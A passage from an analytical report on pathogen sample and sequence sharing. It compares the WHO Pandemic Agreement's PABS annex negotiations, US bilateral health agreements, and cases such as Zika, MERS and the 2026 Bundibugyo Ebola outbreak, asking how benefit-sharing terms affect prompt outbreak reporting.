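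WHO's reviewers recommended that member states consider adding sequence data to the definition. The Assembly made a smaller change in May 2019. Under the second edition of WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*, some companies that use the materials only indirectly must also sign an SMTA2.

The main argument for leaving sequence data free is speed. Scientists need sequences within days to assess a new strain and design tests, and a technical group that advised WHO insisted that benefit-sharing must not slow this down. It is also hard to establish which published sequences went into a finished product. Companies that work from sequences may still owe the annual contribution if they use WHO's network, and many products still require physical viruses, mostly because of regulatory requirements. But a government that publishes a sequence gives up some of its bargaining power. If it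 wants vaccine, it has a reason to withhold both the sequence and the sample.

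## The pandemic agreement's system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing

On 20 May 2025 WHO member states adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that applies the idea behind the PIP Framework to other pathogens with pandemic potential and to their sequence data. It establishes the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system (PABS), under which states would quickly share samples and sequences, and companies would supply WHO with part of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make. Governments have not agreed on how the system would work, and no state can join the treaty until they do.

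Member states left the working rules to an annex. Under Article 31 of the treaty ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), states may sign only after the World Health Assembly adopts the annex. The treaty then enters into force thirty days after the sixtieth ratification. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls such a wait uncommon in international law. All parts of PABS must also start at the same time, so the duty to share viruses cannot take effect until the terms for vaccines are settled. If a pandemic comes first, states are only asked to act voluntarily, under the resolution that adopted the treaty (WHO, 2025).

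### The terms of Article 12

Article 12 places the rapid sharing of samples and sequences "on an equal footing" with the sharing of benefits, as the PIP Framework does for flu viruses.

The firmest benefit depends on WHO declaring a "pandemic emergency", a new level of alarm above the international health emergency it could already declare. The disease must be spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming health systems and seriously disrupting society or trade, or be at high risk of doing each of these. It must also require a coordinated international response. Because high risk is enough, WHO could declare a pandemic emergency before these harms occurred, but it would be unlikely to do so over a few cases in one province.

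Once it does, "each participating manufacturer" must give WHO rapid access "targeting 20%" of its real-time production of vaccines, drugs and tests for the disease. The manufacturer must donate at least 10% of that production, and WHO can buy the rest of its share at affordable prices. "Real-time" means that WHO receives its share as the products are made, rather than after richer buyers have taken theirs.

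The 20% is a target, and the treaty allows the portion for sale to vary with each company's nature and capacity. The target also applies only to companies that sign a contract with WHO. If those companies made half of the world's vaccine, WHO would receive about 10% of world output. The treaty leaves the definition of a participating manufacturer to the annex.

For international health emergencies short of a pandemic, the annex need only contain "options" for access to products. Technical assistance, licences for manufacturers in developing countries and help with smaller outbreaks are also optional. In June 2026, negotiators discussing emergencies short of a pandemic favoured a minimum share of production, but few wanted a single fixed percentage, according to their summary, *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes* (2026).

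### The negotiations since 2025

The working group on the annex was supposed to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2026. On 1 May WHO (2026) announced that the group needed more time, and on 22 May the Assembly moved the deadline to May 2027. The Assembly could hold a special session in late 2026 if the group finished early. Linde Buder of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) that negotiators thought this unlikely.

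The extension also added "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO" to the group's mandate. More than 80 states, mostly from the Africa Group and a coalition called the Group for Equity, had submitted draft contracts in December 2025. Buder thinks the new wording leaves less room for voluntary benefits, or for benefits that WHO would negotiate only after a company had received a virus.

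At the July session, negotiators compared two designs for the whole system, one from the Africa Group and one from the European Union, and adopted neither. In September they turned to what a state must do when it detects a dangerous pathogen. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening called for contracts.

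The latest formal session ran from 2 to 13 November. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, urged delegates to settle for a system that works and improve it later. Pakistan, speaking for its region, argued that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). The session produced no finished annex, but the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, afterwards reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments renewed their aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026) and planned further informal talks for early December.

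### The federated and hybrid models

The Africa Group's federated model and the EU's hybrid model have more in common than the dispute suggests. As Buder explains, both rely on a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and give each sample an identifier that stays attached to any sequence made from it. Both also provide for binding contracts with manufacturers. They differ mainly over how much control a state keeps after supplying a virus.

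| | Federated model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds sequence data | A national or regional database, or another recognised host that the state chooses | Existing databases that WHO recognises |
| When a user becomes bound to share benefits | Before access | Before access, after a promise to sign later, or only if the user chooses to sign |
| Open or registered access | Registered users only | Both, with terms that users accept by a click |
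| What manufacturers sign | A data access agreement and a contract with WHO, before access | A contract with WHO, required before access only on the strictest route |

Under the federated model, scientists could not download a sequence. They would send their analysis to the database that holds the sequence, which would run the analysis and return only the results, such as a list of mutations or a family tree of the virus. WHO would keep a central index of where each sequence is, but would never hold the sequences itself. Manufacturers would have to donate 10% of production and sell another 10% at cost, which is stricter than the treaty's "affordable prices".

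*The Federated Model* (2026), the Africa Group's own paper, puts the time for a query at about 5 to 30 minutes and cites a European genomic network that works this way in 22 countries. That estimate is a poor guide to how fast a country could respond if it had to build such a database first, although a regional centre could act for it. The paper rules out downloads even in an emergency, but a report on the July session describes a softer version in which the supplying state could permit them (Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, *WHO: Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system*, 2026). African governments were still consulting on the details when that session closed, according to *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* (Cullinan, 2026).

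The EU's slides, *PABS hybrid landing zone* (2026), start from the premise that PABS is "non-exclusive". Scientists already share sequences through several databases, and the EU would bring these under common rules instead of replacing them. A state could choose among three routes for its samples and sequences. On the easiest, a company would receive access under basic terms, with an incentive but no duty to sign a benefit-sharing contract. On the middle route, it would promise to sign one later, and on the strictest, it would have to sign before receiving access. Every sample leaving the laboratory network would still need a binding shipping agreement.

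Sangeeta Shashikant and Nithin Ramakrishnan, writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that opposes the hybrid model, object that the middle route has no deadline for companies to sign and no consequence for those that never do. WHO's slow progress in signing agreements with vaccine manufacturers under the PIP Framework supports their objection.

The EU and other industrialised countries reply that requiring full contracts from the first stage of research could slow it down, burden small companies and drive users out of the system. Knowledge Ecology International, another advocacy group, proposes in *IGWG 7* (2026) to attach the duties to the registration and sale of products instead of to access. The risk that users will go elsewhere is real, because a company has reason to sign a contract for access only if it cannot get the same virus without one. Negotiators acknowledged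 this in June when they discussed other rewards for signing, such as research funding and legal certainty. Bilateral deals could open another way around the system. Health Policy Watch's *Africa is Stuck Between Global Pathogen-Sharing Talks and Conflicting US Bilateral Agreements* reports that some African governments were discussing such deals with the United States.

The two sides disagree about user registration for similar reasons. The EU, Norway, Japan and Switzerland opposed it, according to Third World Network. Developing countries argue that if users stay anonymous, WHO would have to trace thousands of them before it could ask anyone for benefits. Registration alone would not make a company share benefits.

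South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) suggests that states' duties to share should begin only once enough manufacturers have joined. Manufacturers would then already be bound when a new virus appeared, so a government could release the sequence at once without giving up its claim to benefits. But manufacturers could also delay the whole system by staying out, unless governments found a way to get them to join.

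### Notice, or samples and sequences?

Article 12 covers samples and sequence data. The duty to notify WHO of a dangerous event still comes from the International Health Regulations, and the treaty does not change states' obligations under other agreements. As adopted, PABS would therefore reward governments for sharing material and data, not for the warning itself.

The September session came closer to joining the two. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that delegations largely agreed on a sequence of steps. A state that detects a pathogen would identify it, assess the risk, notify WHO, make samples and sequences available through designated laboratories or databases, and attach identifiers to them. Delegations did not agree on whether any of these steps would be legally required. For many governments, the answer depends on the access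 conditions and benefits in the final text.

They also disagreed about when the notification period should start. Many states, especially developed countries, want governments to give notice within 24 hours of identifying the pathogen, then provide samples and sequences on request. The EU worries that a government might find a dangerous pathogen and not report it because it poses no active risk. Other governments want to assess the risk before giving notice, since a new virus their scientists find in a remote animal population may pose no immediate danger to people.

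The Regulations' 24-hour reporting deadline starts only after assessment, so the proposal would remove a stage at which officials can stall. It would also make governments report some viruses that never infect anyone, and each such report could alarm trading partners needlessly. Notifying WHO confidentially would reduce that risk, but frequent reports of harmless viruses would make it harder for WHO to pick out the serious ones.

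One delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that if states must share a pathogen because it could cause an international emergency, benefits should also begin at the outbreak stage. Without early benefits, the delegate said, developing countries could not accept duties to share samples and sequences. This demand is reasonable for samples, but states already owe notification under the Regulations without any promise of vaccine. If the annex makes notification part of a larger exchange, some governments may come to think they can withhold it until they receive the benefits.

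Even if the annex included notice, neither model would give a state more for providing it promptly. Like the PIP Framework, the treaty distributes products by public health risk and need, and the Africa Group's paper keeps that rule, so a country would receive the same doses whether it reported on the first day or the thirtieth.

Article 13, which is outside PABS, offers a more direct reward for giving notice. It creates a supply network whose functions include releasing products from international stockpiles to stop outbreaks from growing into emergencies. Such help would raise H, the value of early assistance in the earlier arithmetic, and a government would have to disclose an outbreak to receive it. But the network's exact functions will not be settled before the first meeting of the treaty's parties, which cannot take place until the treaty is in force.

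### An imagined outbreak under both models

Suppose that on day 0 a laboratory in a country with no vaccine factory identifies a new respiratory virus in six patients. The government can notify WHO on day 1 and share the sequence on day 3, or it can say nothing until day 30. Nobody knows yet that on day 20 an infected traveller will fall ill abroad and a laboratory there will sequence the same virus. The dates and sums in this example are invented to show the incentives.

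Under the hybrid model, a government that moves early must pick a route on day 3. If it chooses the easiest route, vaccine companies everywhere can start work that day, and foreign scientists can quickly advise the country on tests and treatment. But companies without a WHO contract owe nothing for the sequence. If the government insists on contracts first, companies that have already signed can start at once, and the others must sign or wait. They may have to wait only until day 20, when the traveller's virus gives them a second source. If the second country chooses the easiest route, they can use its sequence without accepting the first country's terms.

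Under the federated model, the sequence goes into a national or regional database on day 3. Registered scientists can analyse it there, but manufacturers must first sign a contract with WHO. If the country needs a foreign laboratory to sequence the virus, the data still return to the country's database, which would address Indonesia's old complaint that foreign scientists used its viruses without asking. On day 20 the government is in a stronger position than under the hybrid model, provided that the traveller fell ill in a state that follows the same rules, because a laboratory in a state outside the treaty could publish the sequence openly.

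In both cases the government's bargaining power is greatest between day 3 and day 20, when no one else is known to have the virus. If it stays silent until day 30, it loses the chance to use that power. This gives it a reason to offer the sequence early, but with conditions attached, and it may still withhold the sequence if those conditions aren't accepted.

Most of what a country wins by bargaining goes to other countries. Suppose its early sharing under the federated model leads a manufacturer to join that would otherwise have stayed out, and the company makes 100 million doses. WHO receives 20 million of them. If the country's need entitles it to 1% of WHO's supply, it gets 200,000 doses, the same number it would get if the company had joined because of another country's virus. The trade losses that follow the warning fall only on the country that gave it, and neither model compensates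 for them.

The country does gain if the vaccine arrives sooner, and the 20% may increase that gain. Poor countries have less reason to speed up a vaccine that others will buy first. Caribbean states told the July session that small islands ended up at the back of the queue for vaccines during COVID-19, despite prompt sharing of the virus, because they had little purchasing power. Suppose that having a vaccine one month sooner is worth 10 to the country if it must wait behind richer buyers, and 60 if WHO delivers its share promptly. The units are those of the earlier example, where a reward had to exceed 30. The PABS share then adds 50 to the value of sharing a month earlier, but only if the outbreak becomes a pandemic.

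On day 1, with six patients, the government might put that chance at 5%. The PABS share then adds 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, far less than 30. By day 30, with cases in several provinces, the chance might be 50% and the added value 25. But by then other states would be much more likely to find out for themselves, and in the earlier example, no reward is needed once the chance of exposure passes 75%. The promise of vaccine is therefore worth least to the government early in the outbreak, when a warning would help everyone else most.

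A country receives the least when its early warning works best. If notice on day 1 lets WHO and the government contain the virus by day 60, there may never be a pandemic emergency, so no manufacturer would have to deliver the 20%. The country would bear its trade losses and receive only what companies had agreed to provide in lesser emergencies. The Africa Group's paper would release the 20% in a "declared public health emergency". If that includes emergencies below the pandemic level, as the wording suggests, the country would have a claim sooner than the treaty guarantees, but still only after WHO had declared an emergency and a manufacturer had products to deliver.

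## The United States' health aid agreements and the 2026 Ebola epidemic

The United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, and it takes no part in the talks on PABS. Since December 2025 it has made agreements with individual countries instead. Partner governments agree to inform Washington quickly about outbreaks in return for several years of health aid. Unlike the PIP Framework and the adopted text of PABS, these agreements set a deadline for notification.

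### Deadlines for notice and samples

US negotiators work from a template, the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Understanding*. Under it, the partner aims to detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the US government within one day of detection, and complete its initial response within seven more days. CDC's *7-1-7 Framework in Kenya* describes the same time limits as a general benchmark for health systems. Under that benchmark, the one-day notice goes to public health authorities, and the template adds the US government as a recipient.

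A separate specimen agreement covers samples and sequence data. Under the template memorandum, they are due within five days of detection, but under the leaked draft of the specimen agreement, the U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025), they are due within five days of a US request. The United States can request samples only from an outbreak it has heard about, so a government that hides an outbreak would miss no deadline under the specimen agreement.

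Most memoranda run for five years, although Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements* lists four that run for three years. The model specimen agreement runs for 25 years, but either side can leave with a year's notice once the memorandum has ended. The United States could keep using whatever it had already received. Critics often compare five years of aid with 25 years of samples, which leaves out the option to end the specimen agreement early.

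Under the model, if a vaccine, drug or test is "developed primarily" from a country's samples, the US government would in return fill that country's request straight after domestic US needs. It would also make "best efforts" to charge the country no more than it pays. Both promises depend on available funds and US law. Unlike under the PIP Framework, a country's priority would depend on its own samples. But the doses would come late and without a guarantee, so the inducement is small.

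Existing aid provides much stronger pressure. A partner that fails to share samples could lose some or all of the money in its memorandum.

### Kenya's bonus for meeting the targets

Kenya was the first to sign, on 4 December 2025. Under the U.S. and Kenyan governments' *Cooperation Framework* (2025), it can qualify for a "performance incentive", to be spent on health, if it meets all its process and outbreak targets for 2027 or 2028. The framework does not specify an amount. The targets also cover distributing mosquito nets and completing tuberculosis treatment, so Kenya could report every outbreak on time and still miss the payment, unless the United States exercises its option to use a combined score. Kenya could not sue for the money, because both governments agreed that the framework creates no legal rights or obligations.

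The bonus could discourage some reports. A government that discovers an outbreak forty days after it began has already missed the seven-day target for detection, and reporting the outbreak would put that failure on record. A payment based only on how soon the government gives notice after discovery would avoid this problem.

The two governments also plan a fund to send extra staff and supplies to an outbreak. Kenya would have to disclose the outbreak to receive this help.

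### Who signed, and on what terms

By 8 October 2026, 36 countries had signed memoranda, according to *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*, a list kept by the US advocacy group Public Citizen. In July, the group's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026) counted at least eleven countries that had signed specimen agreements, all in Africa. Kenya and Tanzania signed memoranda but say they did not sign specimen agreements. Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* reports that Kenya will share data on request if its regulators approve and the data relate to work the United States supports.

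Governments that signed often won changes. Every specimen agreement whose length is known runs for five, seven or ten years instead of 25, according to Public Citizen's *"America First" Global Health Agreements*. The U.S. State Department's *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) with Cameroon keeps the model's five-day deadline, while its agreements with Eswatini and Mozambique allow more time. Nigeria kept the five-day deadline but obtained better terms on products.

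| Agreement | Time to start sharing after a US request | Duration | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 days | 25 years | |
| Cameroon | 5 days | 10 years, renewable | If a sample is too small to share with the United States, nobody else abroad may have it |
| Eswatini | 7 days | 10 years | Talks in good faith before any cut in aid |
| Mozambique | 8 working days, subject to national approval | 5 years | Written notice when the United States passes samples on |
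| Nigeria | 5 days | 5 years, renewable for 5 more | The same written notice, help with donated products, and credit in publications |

Several governments also changed the template's duty to notify, which covers any outbreak with "epidemic potential", to bring it closer to WHO's definitions of a reportable event. Those countries have promised to tell the United States little more than they must already tell WHO. Lesotho removed from its memorandum the penalty for not sharing samples.

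### The refusals and Zambia's long negotiation

Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia refused the terms. Cullinan (2026), in *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One*, reports that their main objection was to US demands for sensitive health data. These demands go well beyond outbreak notices. The US expects partners to open their health data systems so that its officials can check how the aid performs. Human Rights Watch warns in its *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) that vague wording could extend this access to individual patients' records, including their HIV status.

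Such a demand adds to K, which in the earlier arithmetic is what a government loses by disclosing an outbreak. The refusals are therefore poor evidence that these governments would hide an outbreak, but they suggest that the United States might have obtained more promises of notification if it had asked for notification alone.

Zambia's objections concerned its minerals as well as its data. Cullinan's *December Deals* (2026) reports that Zambia was due to sign on 11 December 2025, but that three days earlier the United States announced a large aid package in exchange for cooperation on mining. A leaked draft made the whole health memorandum depend on a separate economic agreement. Human Rights Watch also describes a leaked memo, written for Secretary of State Marco Rubio, which said that negotiators had needed to "threaten or actually withdraw assistance" to make progress. By late February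 Zambia had rejected the deal, according to allAfrica's *DR Congo Signs $1.2bn US Health Deal* (2026). It signed on 8 October, but only an unsigned draft is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the condition on minerals survived.

### The case for the agreements and against them

The US government presents the agreements as a way to protect Americans and end dependence on aid. The State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025) argues that the charities and contractors who ran earlier programmes had "perverse incentives to self-perpetuate" and little reason to hand the work over to local governments. The new money goes increasingly to governments, which must raise their own health spending as US aid declines. The department described its deal with Côte d'Ivoire as a way to stop outbreaks before they cross borders. Early samples would also help US laboratories and companies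 develop tests and vaccines.

Speed is also an argument for the bilateral approach. The United States signed at least eleven specimen agreements while WHO's members were still negotiating the PABS annex, and most of the published ones took effect thirty days after signature.

Critics object mainly to the exchange of samples for uncertain benefits. Syam and Munoz Tellez (2025), in *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs*, argue that the terms would leave African countries more vulnerable in the next pandemic. Human Rights Watch points out that developers often use samples from several countries, so the US government could deny that a vaccine came "primarily" from any one of them. Public Citizen adds that companies could obtain viruses through the US government without signing the contracts that WHO's members are trying to require.

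The critics are right that the product clause promises little. They are less convincing when they treat the agreements as exclusive, since the model does not stop partners from also sharing through WHO or other networks, as long as they meet their commitments to the United States. Partners may send sequence data to a public database instead of directly to Washington, but only if the US government asks them to. Cameroon's clause on scarce samples is an exception. If the first patient in an outbreak dies and leaves too little material for the United States, Cameroon is not allowed to send it to a WHO laboratory either.

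### Putting existing aid at risk

Under the US agreements, a country that does not report an outbreak could lose money that already pays for HIV drugs and nurses, whereas under the PIP Framework it would keep its other aid. The written threat applies to failure to share samples and data, but either side may end Kenya's framework with the United States on six months' notice, so the United States could also stop aid over a concealed outbreak.

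Such a threat adds to S, the penalty for concealment, so it takes effect only if others discover the concealment. In the earlier example, where the chance of exposure was one half and S was 20, a reward had to exceed 30. If the country also stood to lose aid worth 60, S would rise to 80, the expected penalty would rise by 30, and the country would need no further reward. When the chance of exposure is one half, a threat has to be twice as large as a reward to have the same effect.

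The threat is weaker if the country may lose the aid anyway. With a one-in-three chance that the United States will stop the aid for an unrelated reason, silence puts only 40 at risk on average, and the necessary reward rises back to 10. Partners have reason to fear this. South Africa reported Omicron promptly in 2021, but the Trump administration has since refused the country further aid, mainly because of South Africa's domestic racial policies and its case against Israel at the International Court of Justice. The planned aid also shrinks. Kenya's is due to fall from about $414 million in 2026 to $161 million in 2030, so Kenya will have less to lose each year.

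The agreements also differ from a multilateral system in who receives the warning. Kenya's framework bars both governments from passing information exchanged under it to third parties without written consent, unless the law requires it. A government may find it easier to give confidential notice, because its trading partners may not hear of it. But its neighbours may not hear of it either, unless the government also notifies WHO, as the International Health Regulations require for serious events.

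### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

The Democratic Republic of the Congo signed its memorandum on 26 February 2026. The United States promised $900 million over five years, and the Congolese government promised $300 million in additional health spending. Disease surveillance was among the purposes. The two governments signed a specimen agreement the same day, and it took effect on 28 March, according to the U.S. State Department (2026).

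According to WHO, Ebola began to spread in the country that same February. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus first identified in Uganda in 2007. The outbreak was not declared until 15 May, 76 to 103 days after transmission began, depending on which day in February it started.

The US template allows eight days from an outbreak's emergence to notice. This period is not quite comparable to the time governments take to declare an Ebola outbreak, because they usually wait for a laboratory to confirm it, while the template's one-day deadline for notice runs from the detection of a suspected outbreak. Health workers' alerts about unexplained deaths could therefore trigger the deadline before anyone had identified the virus.

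Bundibugyo virus was difficult to identify because the available tests missed it. Molecular tests detect short stretches of a virus's genetic code, and the most widely used Ebola tests target the Zaire species, which caused most of Congo's earlier outbreaks, so a patient with Bundibugyo virus can test negative. A false negative may be worse than no result, since doctors may rule out Ebola and stop isolating the patient. If they still suspect Ebola, they must send the sample to a laboratory with a broader test or sequencing equipment.

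The distance to such laboratories added to the delay, and armed conflict made it harder to reach patients and move samples. Direct Relief's photo essay *From Treatment Center to Laboratory* (2026) shows the people who transported the samples during the response. A suitable test close to the first patients would have reduced the effect of both the distance and the fighting.

Aid cuts had also weakened Congo's health system. The United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, in 2025 and intended the new agreements to replace the agency's health programmes. But implementation did not begin when the agreements were signed. On 6 November 2026, *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, still listed it as due later in the year. Congo therefore entered the epidemic with less support from the old programmes and little or none from the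 new agreements.

The epidemic is a poor test of whether the bargain brings earlier warnings. Congo signed in the month transmission began, and the specimen agreement had been in force for only 48 days when the outbreak was declared. Congo had also been declaring Ebola outbreaks for decades without any such agreement, so even a quick report in 2026 would have been weak evidence of the aid's effect. A later dispute concerned the sharing of Bundibugyo virus samples, not the warning.

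The epidemic is better evidence about detection. No bonus or threat could have made officials report a virus that their tests had missed. Suppose a government takes 80 days to recognise an outbreak and five more to report it. A reward that persuaded it to report at once would save five days, while a local test that cut recognition to 30 days would save 50. When recognition accounts for most of the delay, funding tests and sample transport will save more days than rewarding prompt reporting.

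The US agreements do include money for detection. In Kenya, the United States plans to train at least 250 people a year in detecting and responding to outbreaks, and to support ten regional public health centres. It budgets about $4.5 million a year for surveillance and outbreak response, roughly 1% of its planned aid to Kenya in 2026, although separate funds for laboratories and data systems should also help. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, notes that the model depends on a relatively effective state. It is therefore hardest to make the model work in countries with weak governments or continuing conflict, where outbreaks can go unrecognised longest.

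Travel bans followed the declaration, as they had followed South Africa's report of Omicron. The model specimen agreement contains no promise to keep borders open or to compensate a partner for lost trade. A government that notifies the United States within a day must still bear those losses, including any from US restrictions.

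## Do benefit-sharing conditions slow the sharing of samples and data?

Promising benefits in return for samples is meant to encourage sharing, but it can also delay it, because both sides must first agree on the terms. The PIP Framework and the US agreements are meant to settle those terms before an outbreak. Without an agreement in place, a laboratory that wants a new virus may have to negotiate with a government during an emergency.

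How much benefit-sharing conditions delay sharing depends on what the government would have done without them. Two months of negotiation delay a shipment by nearly two months if the government would otherwise have sent the virus the next week, but cause no delay if it would otherwise have sent nothing. The conditions also cause no delay if the shipment would have waited just as long for an export licence or a courier.

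### Consent and contract under the Nagoya Protocol

The Nagoya Protocol is a supplement to the Convention on Biological Diversity. Governments adopted it in 2010, it took effect in October 2014, and about 140 parties have joined. It turns the Convention's general rules on consent and benefits into procedures. A party may waive the consent requirement, and several European countries do, but others apply it to viruses as well as to plants. The usual steps for a foreign laboratory are these:

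1. It finds the authority that grants access. Each party must name one, often in the environment ministry, where officials may never have handled a request for a virus.
2. It applies for prior informed consent. Officials may want to know the purpose of the research and who else will receive the material, which nobody may know in the first week of an outbreak.
3. It negotiates "mutually agreed terms" on patents, publication, transfer to others and the provider's share of any benefits. The Protocol sets no time limit, and neither side can yet tell what the virus is worth.
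4. It receives a permit. Once the authority registers this with an international clearing house, it serves as proof of legal access.

A shipment can also stall at the receiving end. European Union law requires users to check that they have legal access to a sample and to stop work if they cannot get the right papers, so a cautious laboratory may decline a sample with an unclear history. If the original terms did not allow the recipient to pass the virus on, a vaccine company that needs it may have to start again at step 2.

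The Protocol asks parties to "pay due regard" to health emergencies when they write their laws, but it does not require them to release a pathogen first and negotiate later. EU law comes closer. When a pathogen is the likely cause of an international health emergency, a European laboratory may begin work first and complete the paperwork within three months, or within one month of the threat ending if that is sooner. This excuses the laboratory only under EU law, and the country of origin can still refuse to ship the pathogen.

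Some delays would remain even if every government shared its viruses without conditions. Ebola samples need certified packaging, a carrier willing to take them, import permits and a high-containment laboratory to receive them. Scientists may also hold data back to publish first. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, researchers released 99 virus genomes from 78 patients in Sierra Leone, and then no new genomes became public for about three months.

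### Seasonal influenza

The PIP Framework supplies standard terms only for flu viruses with pandemic potential, so national access laws can still apply to seasonal flu viruses. Timing matters for seasonal viruses because WHO recommends vaccine strains each February for the northern winter and each September for the southern one, and manufacturers need about six months to produce the doses. A virus that arrives two weeks after the February meeting may miss a whole season, while a two-week delay in April might do no harm. WHO has a little flexibility, as in 2019, when it postponed its choice of one strain by a month for scientific reasons and manufacturers still delivered.

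The best-known reports of legal delays come from industry. IFPMA, the international federation of drug companies, has collected incidents in which national laws delayed the sharing of seasonal viruses or left manufacturers unsure whether they could use them. Its members would have to pay for the benefits, so they have an interest in finding such incidents. Calculating how often delays occur would also require comparing the incidents with the thousands of seasonal samples that pass through WHO's network each year.

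Independent figures took longer to appear. In May 2019, more than four years after the Protocol took effect, the World Health Assembly asked WHO to collect data on virus sharing and to identify specific cases where something had hindered it. The industry's reports are good evidence that access laws sometimes delay the sharing of seasonal flu viruses, but poor evidence of how often or for how long.

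### Zika samples from Brazil

By early February 2016, Brazil was investigating thousands of suspected cases of babies born with unusually small heads. Scientists abroad wanted Zika virus samples to test whether the virus was the cause, but officials estimated that Brazil had provided fewer than 20. Marcos Espinal of the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's office for the Americas, said the estimate was probably right and that lawyers had to be involved.

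Brazil passed a new law on genetic resources in May 2015. It took effect that November, but the government did not issue the detailed rules until May 2016. For about six months, researchers who sent material abroad risked breaking a law that they had no clear way to comply with. This happened because the law took effect before the government had written the rules, not because the government was holding out for better terms. The Nagoya Protocol was not the direct cause, because Brazil did not join it until 2021.

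Laboratories abroad worked with older Zika viruses from the Pacific and elsewhere. They also found Brazilian virus without relying on Brazil to send samples. In February 2016, doctors in Slovenia published a complete genome recovered from the fetus of a woman infected while living in Brazil. The shortage probably slowed work to check tests against the current strain more than it slowed basic research, but the length of any delay can't be determined from the number of samples.

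### MERS and the Dutch laboratory's contract

The dispute over MERS, a coronavirus that causes severe pneumonia, also involved a contract, but one written by the recipient. In June 2012 Ali Mohamed Zaki, a virologist at a hospital in Jeddah, sent a dead patient's sample to the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, where scientists identified a new virus. Zaki had not obtained the Saudi health ministry's permission. He announced the discovery on an international email list in September.

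Erasmus applied for a patent and required other laboratories to sign a material transfer agreement before receiving the virus. At the May 2013 World Health Assembly, the Saudi deputy health minister, Ziad Memish, complained that three months had passed before his ministry learned of the discovery, and that the patent and the agreement were holding back work on tests. Erasmus denied this and said it had supplied the virus free of charge to dozens of laboratories.

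The three months ran from the patient's illness to the announcement, so they do not measure how long anyone waited for a signed agreement. Researchers could also use the sequence without the virus. When an air ambulance brought a patient from Qatar to London that September, British scientists matched his virus to the Dutch one within days. The agreement probably delayed some laboratories, but it protected the interests of a Dutch institution, and Saudi Arabia had been promised nothing. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether benefit-sharing with the country of origin slows sharing, although it shows why such a country might want terms of its own.

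### The dispute over Bundibugyo virus in 2026

A more recent case is the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In June the news outlet Semafor, citing Bloomberg, reported that disagreements over pathogen sharing had slowed laboratory testing for new treatments and vaccines. Semafor gave the matter one sentence and did not specify the parties, the terms in dispute or the length of the delay. The disagreements might have concerned benefits, but they could equally have been about credit for publications or, as with MERS, conditions that a recipient had set.

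Congo had shared a good deal by then. ANRS MIE's *Emergency Scientific Consultation on the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus Outbreak* (2026), the report of a meeting that the French research agency organised with WHO and Africa's public health agency, records that a "substantial number" of sequences from the outbreak were public by 22 May, one week after the declaration. Nigeria Health Watch, an advocacy organisation, also wrote in May, about a month before the reported dispute, that Congo was sharing both samples and data, though this was not an official Congolese statement.

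Vaccine design did not have to wait for the virus itself. By the time of the May meeting, Oxford University and the US company Moderna had versions of their vaccines aimed at Bundibugyo virus. Moran (2026), in *Work underway on vaccines, antivirals against rare Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak*, reported animal studies of a newly designed vaccine less than two weeks after the declaration.

Physical virus is more useful for the next stage, in which scientists test whether a vaccinated animal's antibodies stop the virus, or whether the animal survives infection. Foreign laboratories had older stocks for these tests. Two of the experimental vaccines that ANRS MIE listed had fully protected monkeys against Bundibugyo virus. But according to the University of St Andrews' *Scientists identify distinct Ebola lineage behind 2026 outbreak*, the 2026 virus differs genetically from those of earlier outbreaks.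 Developers could begin with an old strain, but would still want to confirm their results with the new one. A dispute over samples could plausibly have slowed that confirmation while barely affecting vaccine design.

Patient testing was also slow, for other reasons. Reuters' *Ebola testing stalled in three Congo labs due to shortages, says WHO* (2026) reported that laboratories in Goma, Bukavu and Lwiro had run out of the chemicals they needed. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* reported that WHO did not approve a genetic test for Bundibugyo virus under its emergency procedure until 2 July, 48 days after the declaration. Neither source connects these problems to benefit terms.

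Health workers gave the first doses of an experimental vaccine in Ituri province on 30 November, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). By then 199 days had passed since the declaration, and the epidemic had killed thousands of people. The dispute's share of that time is unknown. A 30-day delay to the whole programme would account for about 15% of it. The effect could have been smaller, because developers were doing several things at once, and a late laboratory result would delay the programme only if everything else was ready first. In Think Global Health's *The Race to Develop an Ebola Bundibugyo Vaccine*, Nicole Lurie of CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, says CEPI paid for doses before the animal studies and first human trials had finished.

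### The case for setting terms

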